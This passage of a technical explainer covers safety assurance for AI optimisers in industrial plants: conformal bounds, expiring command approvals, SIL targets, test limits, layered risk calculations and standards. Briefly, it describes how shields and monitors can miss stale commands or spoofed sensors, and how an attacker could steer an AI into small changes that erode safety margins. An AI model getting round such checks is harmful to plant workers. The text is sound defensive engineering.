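All these monitors need a bound on how far the plant may deviate from its model. Conformal prediction derives one from data without assuming a particular probability distribution. An engineer records *n* runs and gives each a score, such as the largest residual in the run. The method assumes that these scores and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Then

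*P*(next score ≤ *q*) ≥ 1 − *ε*

where *q* is the *k*-th smallest recorded score and *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up. The formula works because the next score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking. With 99 one-hour runs of the tank and *ε* = 5%, *k* is 95. If the 95th smallest score is 0.43, the largest residual in the next hour will be at most 0.43 with a probability of at least 95%.

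A bound that may fail in 5% of hours could fail more than once a day. To reduce *ε* to 1 in 10,000, the engineer needs at least 9,999 runs, or almost 14 months of continuous recording. The probability is also an average over all runs, so the bound may fail much more often on an unusually hot day. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) adds that a conformal region contains a future run with the stated probability but can leave out much of what the system can reach.

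*Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control* (2026), which concerns power grids, gives each simulated run a single score, the worst error at any moment and on any machine. The guarantee needs to cover every moment of a run because the controller determines when the bound is used, and might use it exactly when it fails. Using one score per run also avoids treating overlapping parts of the same run as independent evidence.

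Drift breaks exchangeability, because runs recorded with a clean cooling system are not interchangeable with runs after deposits have built up. Feedback also breaks it, because the bound affects which decisions the AI can make, and those decisions can change the residuals. Suppose the recorded runs kept the tank at 75 °C, and the new bound allows the AI to run it at 79 °C. If the liquid heats up faster at higher temperatures, the residuals will be larger than the recorded ones. The power-grid paper acknowledges that its assumption holds only approximately once its controller is running, and checks the coverage by experiment.

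Some methods update the bound during operation. *Neural Barriers* (2026) calls exchangeability a strong assumption for measurements taken over time. Its coverage was too low at the start of the experiments and improved as data accumulated, so it offers little protection if the plant is in danger in the first minutes. Adaptive conformal inference widens the bound after each miss and narrows it otherwise. The standard version reacts only to whether a miss occurred, so a miss of 0.01 degrees counts the same as a miss of 5 degrees. A plant can also leave its safe region before the bound adapts.

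Conformal prediction can also set a deadline for recovery. *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy* (Shojaei, 2026) describes a simulated spacecraft whose controller infers actuator faults during flight and adapts to them. Within the range of faults covered in training, the controller recovered from 97.8% of those that reversed an actuator's effect and 94.4% of those that changed its strength. Outside that range, even a retrained version recovered from only 57 to 67% of faults. A shield that switches to a safe mode at the first sign of trouble and stays there would prevent many of these recoveries. With a conformal recovery deadline, the controller remained 94.5% autonomous and the shield still caught cases that did not recover.

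For the tank, such a deadline could be based on how long past recoveries took. If the 95th shortest of 99 recoveries took six minutes, a normal recovery has at most a 5% chance of missing a six-minute deadline. This limits false alarms, but whether the tank can safely wait six minutes depends on the safe set.

### Commands that arrive after the plant has changed

An instruction that is safe when the AI chooses it can be unsafe by the time it reaches the equipment. This is a particular problem with language models, because they take time to answer and their instructions may have to wait for an operator's confirmation.

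Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, studied delayed approvals in simulations of five self-adjusting software systems, including a sensor network and a job dispatcher. Even when every approval was correct at first, between 3.4 and 24.7% had expired eight simulation steps later. The team then gave each approval a lifetime:

lifetime = distance from the limit ÷ recent average change per step

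With this rule, only 0 to 1.8% of approvals expired before use. The main test used a fixed reference check in place of a language model. In a separate audit, all four language models tested issued approvals that were invalid by the time they were used.

Shraga and colleagues call their lifetime a heuristic, because a sudden change can be much larger than the recent average. If the tank is at 75 °C with the valve at 0.4, closing the valve to 0.2 is safe up to 78 °C. If the temperature had recently changed by 0.1 degrees a minute, the approval would last 30 minutes under their rule. But the worst disturbance can warm the tank by 0.5 degrees a minute, so only six minutes are provably safe. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) calculates provable time limits beforehand, so the software scheduling commands needs no plant model during operation.

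A time limit does not help when someone changes the plant a few milliseconds after the check. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) calls this the execution gap. In its example, a language model decides to restart a conveyor, and an operator pauses the line to clear a jam before the command arrives. The command is still correctly written, but it would start the conveyor while the operator is working on it.

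The line's controller holds the authoritative record of whether the line is paused, but the software that checks commands normally reads a copy, which lags behind. D'Agati and colleagues sent restart commands and wrote a pause into the controller up to 200 milliseconds later. Every check that read a copy could miss a pause written during a certain interval. In a test network on one server, at least half of the pauses written 6 to 16 milliseconds after the command were missed. The corresponding interval was 20 to 40 milliseconds on a local wireless network and began at 160 milliseconds over a long-distance connection. Recording each authorisation in the central database in a single indivisible step did not eliminate the problem.

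The only check that worked ran inside the controller, in the same scan that carries out the command. The team tried two versions. In one, the controller checks that the line is running. In the other, the line's state has a version number that increases with every change, and the controller refuses a command if the number has changed since the earlier check.

| Last check | Restarted a paused line | Restarted after a pause had come and gone |
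|---|---|---|
| On a copy of the state | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 |
| In the controller: is the line running? | 0 of 1,100 | 285 of 1,000 |
| In the controller: is the version number unchanged? | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 |

The zeros follow from the design, as D'Agati and colleagues say, and the other numbers depend on when the team wrote the pauses, so the length of the unprotected interval is the more useful measurement. On OpenPLC, a software PLC, about one in six commands acted on a paused line when the check was made on a copy, and none of 180 did when either check ran in the controller.

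The version number should cover only what the command depends on. When one number covered the controller's whole state and three other variables each changed 20 times a second, 37% of valid commands never ran. At 100 changes a second, none ran. With a separate number for the line's state, the controller accepted all 800 valid commands.

By contrast, a failed check must never delay a stop command. The system designed by D'Agati and colleagues releases stops without checking the plant's state and cancels earlier commands for the same equipment. This cancellation reduced the number of restart commands that went out after the stop from 238 of 330 to zero.

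A controller can protect only the information it owns. In the tank, the PLC reads the thermometer and sets the valve, so the shield should run on the PLC, in the same scan that moves the valve. If a command also depends on a recipe in the scheduling system, the PLC has only a copy of the recipe, and the interval remains. The tests also used software controllers without physical outputs, so there has not yet been a trial on real equipment.

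How often the gap matters depends at least as much on how the plant schedules its work as on how long a command waits. In one workshop's production log, fewer than 1% of decisions became outdated within a minute, except those made just as a machine became free. After an hour, between 5 and 43% were outdated, depending on the scheduling.

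## Estimating the remaining risk and making the safety case

The example tank can still overheat even if every proof about it is valid and the shield runs in the same scan that moves the valve, because a valve can stick and a thermometer can drift. The owner has to show that this will happen rarely enough, using a written argument called a safety case, which states what the plant must achieve and links each claim to evidence.

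### A tolerable rate instead of zero

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. Its standards allow some risk to remain. ISO/IEC TR 5469 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and engineers have to reduce it until it is tolerable in the given context.

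A target of zero failures would not help engineers choose between designs. Any real valve can fail, so every design would miss the target, and nobody could tell whether a second valve would help more than a second thermometer. The tolerable rate still has to be very low. If 1,000 plants each averaged one dangerous failure in ten million hours, there would be almost one failure a year among them.

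IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, grades protective functions in four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that has to act at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, the level depends on how often the function fails when needed. For a function that acts more often or continuously, the level depends on the number of dangerous failures per hour.

| SIL | Failures when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
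|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, contrasts the hourly rates with the 80 to 99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for. The units differ, but the gap remains when accuracy is converted to errors per hour. A controller that decides once a minute and is 99% accurate makes 0.6 errors an hour. If every error were dangerous, it would have to err less than once in six million decisions to reach even SIL 1.

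### What testing can show

A finished program has a failure rate even though it does not wear out and is either right or wrong for a given input and internal state. The plant feeds it inputs in an unpredictable order, and some of them may expose a fault. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses this model to calculate how much testing a low failure rate requires.

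Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in any hour, independently of the other hours. The chance of *n* hours without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*)

If a system has probability *p* of failing in any hour, the chance that it runs for *n* hours without a failure drops to 5% when *pn* is about 3. After *n* hours without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that *p* is below 3/*n*. A year without a failure is 8,760 hours, so it shows only that the system fails less than about once in 2,900 hours. To show a rate below one in ten million, the test has to run for 30 million hours, or 3,400 years. If one failure occurs during the test, it has to run for about 47 million hours.

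Testing many copies at once shortens the wait, but not enough. Butler and Finelli consider a flight computer that may fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear. A plant owner usually has one copy, or a few that all differ slightly.

Finding and repairing faults does not solve the problem either. Butler and Finelli took data from six experimental programs and assumed that each repair would reduce the failure rate by the same factor. Even on this optimistic assumption, finding just the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

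Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones are harder to find and repairing them helps less. In tests of one command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

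Littlewood and Strigini add that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failures can show that it did not. This is a bigger problem for neural networks than for ordinary programs, because retraining can change a network's response to any input.

### Simulation, rare events and earlier evidence

Slow systems are an exception if engineers can test them much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing to reach their target if each test took a tenth of a second. A system with ten inputs a second would need more than a million years.

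The tank's controller makes one decision a minute. If a computer can simulate each minute in a tenth of a second, 30 million hours of operation take 5.7 years on one computer or three weeks on 100. Butler and Finelli warn that someone must also check whether each answer was correct, which can take longer than producing it. For the tank, this check is easy because the program only has to compare the temperature with 80 °C.

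But those 30 million hours are evidence about the simulated tank. According to Littlewood and Strigini, nobody knew in 1993 how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. TR 5469 likewise allows a statistical confidence limit on an AI's error only if the test data are similar enough to what the AI will meet in operation. Simulation and operation can differ enough to reverse a result, as in the Darmstadt heating network, where a simulated saving became a small loss in operation.

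Rare-event sampling reduces the simulation needed by concentrating on dangerous cases. Suppose the tank's coolant pump fails once in 10,000 hours. Almost all ordinary simulations would contain no pump failure, so the engineer starts every run with one. If 30,000 such runs end safely, the chance of overheating after a pump failure is below 3/30,000, or one in 10,000, with 95% confidence. Multiplying this by the pump's failure rate gives a rate of overheating after pump failures below 10⁻⁸ an hour. Ordinary simulation would need 300 million simulated hours to establish the same bound.

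Another version, called splitting, saves the runs that come close to the limit and continues each one many times with different disturbances. If one run in 100 reaches 78 °C, one in 100 of the continuations reaches 79 °C, and one in 100 of those passes 80 °C, the overall probability is one in a million. About 10,000 runs are enough for a rough estimate, while ordinary simulation would need millions. Both methods cover only the faults someone has put into the simulator, and the first also needs a reliable figure for how often the pump fails.

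A Bayesian estimate can also include earlier evidence, and the result depends heavily on it. If an engineer has no such evidence, treats all failure rates as equally likely, and then sees a system run for four years without a dangerous failure, the probability that it will run for another four years without one is exactly one half. The ENEOS controller has been in routine use for a little over four years, so its record alone supports about 50% confidence that it will run for another four years without a dangerous failure.

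If the earlier evidence is worth *m* clean hours, the 95% limit after *n* more is 3/(*m* + *n*). An engineer who claims a rate below one in ten million per hour after one year of operation relies on earlier evidence for 99.97% of the required hours. The safety case must therefore explain where that evidence comes from.

A proof is one possible source. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby studied systems with two protective channels, one complex and one simple enough that it may contain no faults at all. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how this structure gives assessors a simple formula, even though they cannot know the true failure probability:

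P(both fail) ≤ P(complex channel fails) × P(simple channel contains a fault)

If the complex channel fails in one emergency out of 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the simple one contains a fault, both will fail in at most one emergency out of 100,000. A good proof justifies lowering the 1%. Judging how far doubts about the two channels are linked is harder. They could be linked, for instance, if both teams worked from the same mistaken requirement. The formula covers only design faults, so hardware failures need a separate calculation.

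### Adding up the layers

Most plants need a calculation that includes several imperfect layers. Suppose the AI proposes 0.1 unsafe instructions an hour for the tank. The shield misses 1% of them, and the safety instrumented system fails to act in 1% of the cases that get past the shield. Assume for now that every instruction missed by both layers overheats the tank. If the layers fail independently, the rate is

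0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 an hour

or about once in 11 years. Now suppose that 5% of the shield's failures also disable the safety system, perhaps because both depend on the same power supply. The rate becomes

0.1 × 0.01 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00006 an hour

or about once in two years. Engineers call such a shared failure a common-cause failure. Although it affects only one shield failure in 20, it makes overheating six times as frequent.

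Shared failures also affect which improvement is worth making. Making the safety system ten times as reliable would reduce the rate only from 0.00006 to 0.00005 an hour, because the shared failures would remain. Cutting the shared failures from 5% to 0.5% would reduce it to 0.000015 an hour with the same safety system.

Independence is hard to establish by experiment. To confirm the figure of 0.00001 directly, the owner would have to run the whole arrangement for 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without overheating. Butler and Finelli make the same objection to systems that run several separately written programs and take a vote. The very low failure rates claimed for these systems depend on the programs failing independently, and testing long enough to confirm this is as impractical as testing the whole system. It is more realistic to inspect the arrangement for shared sensors, power, networks,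 software libraries and maintenance crews.

The calculation also shows that an optimiser can make the safety system behind it act more often. If the optimiser makes 0.1 unsafe proposals an hour and the shield misses 1% of them, up to nine dangerous situations a year reach the safety system, whose designers may have planned for one in a decade. When there is more than one a year, IEC 61508 grades the system by failures per hour, so an assessment based on rare emergencies no longer applies.

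### What a proof of the shield leaves

A proof that the shield's logic is correct removes only part of the 1% that the shield misses. Suppose that of every 100 misses, 60 come from a stuck valve, 25 from a wrong temperature reading, 10 from a mistake in the requirement and 5 from faulty logic. The proof eliminates the last five, which lowers the miss rate from 1% to 0.95%. In a complicated shield, faulty logic might cause most of the misses, and the proof would then eliminate most of them.

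Hardware needs regular testing to limit how long faults go unnoticed, which work on the software cannot do. If a valve fails unnoticed once in 50 years on average and the operators test it every year, a fault lasts about half a year before they find it, so the valve is out of order about 1% of the time. Monthly tests reduce this to less than 0.1%.

An error in the requirement can defeat every layer at once. If a new feedstock decomposes at 76 °C, the vessel will burst even though the shield and the safety system both enforce their 80 °C limit as designed. TR 5469 classes such an error as a systematic failure, one with a definite cause that disappears only when someone changes the design or the procedures. A second layer helps only if its designers did not make the same mistake.

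The tank's safety case therefore needs different evidence for each kind of claim:

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The shield's logic is correct | Proof, checked by a second tool | Bugs in the tools |
| The disturbance stays within its bound | Plant records, runtime monitor | Conditions not yet seen |
| Sensors and valves work | Failure records, regular tests | Faults between tests |
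| The layers fail separately | Inspection for shared parts | Links nobody noticed |
| 80 °C is the right limit | Hazard study, independent review | Hazards nobody listed |

Only the first claim rests mainly on proof. Hardware failures are easier to quantify than the last two doubts, for which the safety case has to rely on expert judgement.

### Safety filters as risk reduction

Hess and colleagues, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, examined where a safety filter fits into such an argument. They write the rate of severe harm as a product of four factors:

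harm = *R* × *P*(E) × *P*(C) × *P*(S)

*R* is how often hazardous behaviour occurs, *P*(E) the chance that it leads to a critical event, *P*(C) the chance that nothing can control that event, and *P*(S) the chance that severe harm follows. For the tank, *R* is the 0.1 unsafe instructions an hour. Suppose that one in five would overheat the tank if nothing intervened, and that one overheated tank in ten injures someone. With the common-cause failures included, both layers fail in about 0.06% of cases. The rate of injuries is then

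0.1 × 0.2 × 0.0006 × 0.1 = 0.0000012 an hour

or about one in 95 years.

A filter reduces *P*(C) by keeping the plant in states from which a safe action still exists. Hess and colleagues state that it could reduce *P*(C) to zero only if engineers knew every possible disturbance and harmful state and measured everything accurately. In a real plant, they say, the filter can lower *P*(C) but not eliminate it. A safety case that used a proof to justify a value of zero would leave out failures such as stuck valves and wrong readings.

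The safety case also needs an estimate of how often the disturbance exceeds its bound, because the proof does not cover the hours when it does. Estimating this frequency, like any small probability, requires long records.

Hess and colleagues also link filters to the recommendation in recent standards that engineers monitor an AI and intervene when it leaves its assumed conditions. They expect filters to reduce testing, because one proof can cover a class of situations. However, they say this reduction has not been measured, and their analysis assumes a perfectly measured state. Their comparison shows where the filter enters the calculation, but the plant's engineers still have to supply the value.

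### What the standards allow

Fink and colleagues point out that IEC 61511 has no rules for using neural networks in safety instrumented systems. According to TR 5469, established functional safety standards generally do not cover AI, and some explicitly forbid it.

TR 5469 is guidance, with no binding requirements. It offers an example of a classification based on what the AI does:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the tank |
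|---|---|---|
| A | Part of the running safety function | A network that decides when to shut down |
| B | Used only to develop the safety function | A language model that writes the shutdown program |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | An optimiser that causes more shutdowns |
| D | Outside it and unable to affect it | A fully separated forecast of coolant prices |

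A second scale sorts the technology into three classes. Class I technology can follow existing standards, Class II needs additional methods, and for Class III no adequate methods were known when the report appeared. Deep learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III. Class III technology cannot be approved at levels A to C, but any class is acceptable at level D.

For an energy-saving AI, the distinction between levels C and D matters most. TR 5469 gives a change in how often the safety system must act as an example of level C, and an optimiser that gains from running a tank hot can easily cause such a change. The AI may continue learning during operation only at level D. Luo and colleagues retrained their cooling controller every day, so they would have to argue for level D.

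TR 5469 favours an architecture that tolerates failures over improving the AI alone. It recommends backup controllers and barrier functions, and cautions that simple output limits can be so tight that the AI merely imitates the limiter. It also notes that a human supervisor does not always reduce the risk enough and can add new risks.

ISO and IEC are turning this guidance into a technical specification, TS 22440, because, according to the British standards body BSI, gaps in the existing standards make it difficult for industries to adopt AI. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project notice, the scope includes conventional safety functions that guard a system using AI, a description that fits a shield or an interlock. The comment period for the draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed in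 April 2026. The specification was still a draft at the end of June, when the functional safety company Reynolds & Moore (2026) warned in a webinar that the specification's content might change.

In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, expects that anyone who defended AI in a safety function today would have to explain why they took the risk. Kindermann adds that engineers may at some point have to explain instead why they did not use an AI that would have prevented an accident.

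### What European law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. This requirement applies to AI that performs a safety function, so it would not normally cover an optimiser with a conventional shield and a separate safety system. The regulation covers machines such as pumps and compressors, but a complete chemical plant does not usually count as one machine.

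The AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a safety component more broadly, as one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. An optimiser that can overheat a tank could meet the second condition even though its only task is to save coolant. The owner could argue that, because of the shield, a failure of the AI endangers nobody, which gives the safety case legal weight as well.

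The Act treats AI safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The original text applied these duties from August 2026, and from August 2027 for AI in products such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a plant owner should check the text in force before planning around any of these dates.

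### The objection from process safety

Many process-safety engineers doubt that guarantees about an AI address the right problem. In *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, Koelemij (2026) draws on more than 45 years in process automation to argue that every operator, controller and sensor will eventually be wrong, so the plant must stay safe even when the AI cannot be trusted. The AI may optimise the process, but it must never also protect it, and it must have no means of changing shutdown logic or trip settings. Koelemij also warns that an attacker could manipulate the AI into making many small changes, each plausible by itself, that gradually use up the plant's safety margin.

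A shield answers part of this objection because it stops small steps as well as large ones from taking the tank out of its safe set. But an attacker who controls the thermometer defeats the shield, and an AI that stays just inside the safe set all day leaves less room for a disturbance larger than the proof allows for. Koelemij is right that a separate safety system has to remain.

Process safety engineers also prefer removing a hazard to guarding against it, and IEC 61508 puts inherently safe design before protective devices. A different solvent that kept the tank's liquid stable up to 150 °C would protect people better than any shield. A spring that opens the coolant valve when the power fails would also help, and neither measure depends on what the AI does.

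The shield should also get only limited credit in the safety case, because it normally runs on the plant's ordinary controller and reads the same thermometer. Under IEC 61511, engineers can count a protective function in the ordinary control system as reducing risk by a factor of ten at most, unless they build it to the rules for safety systems. They must then assume that the shield misses 10% of unsafe instructions instead of 1%. The tank's estimated overheating rate becomes 0.0001 per hour, or about once in 14 months, before counting common-cause failures.

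The owner can build the shield to the stricter rules, add another independent layer, or train the AI to propose fewer unsafe instructions. If the AI proposed only 0.01 unsafe instructions an hour, the calculated rate would return to 0.00001. A rate of 0.01 is high enough to test, since 300 representative hours without an unsafe proposal would show with 95% confidence that the AI's rate is no higher than that. The owner would have to repeat the test after every retraining.
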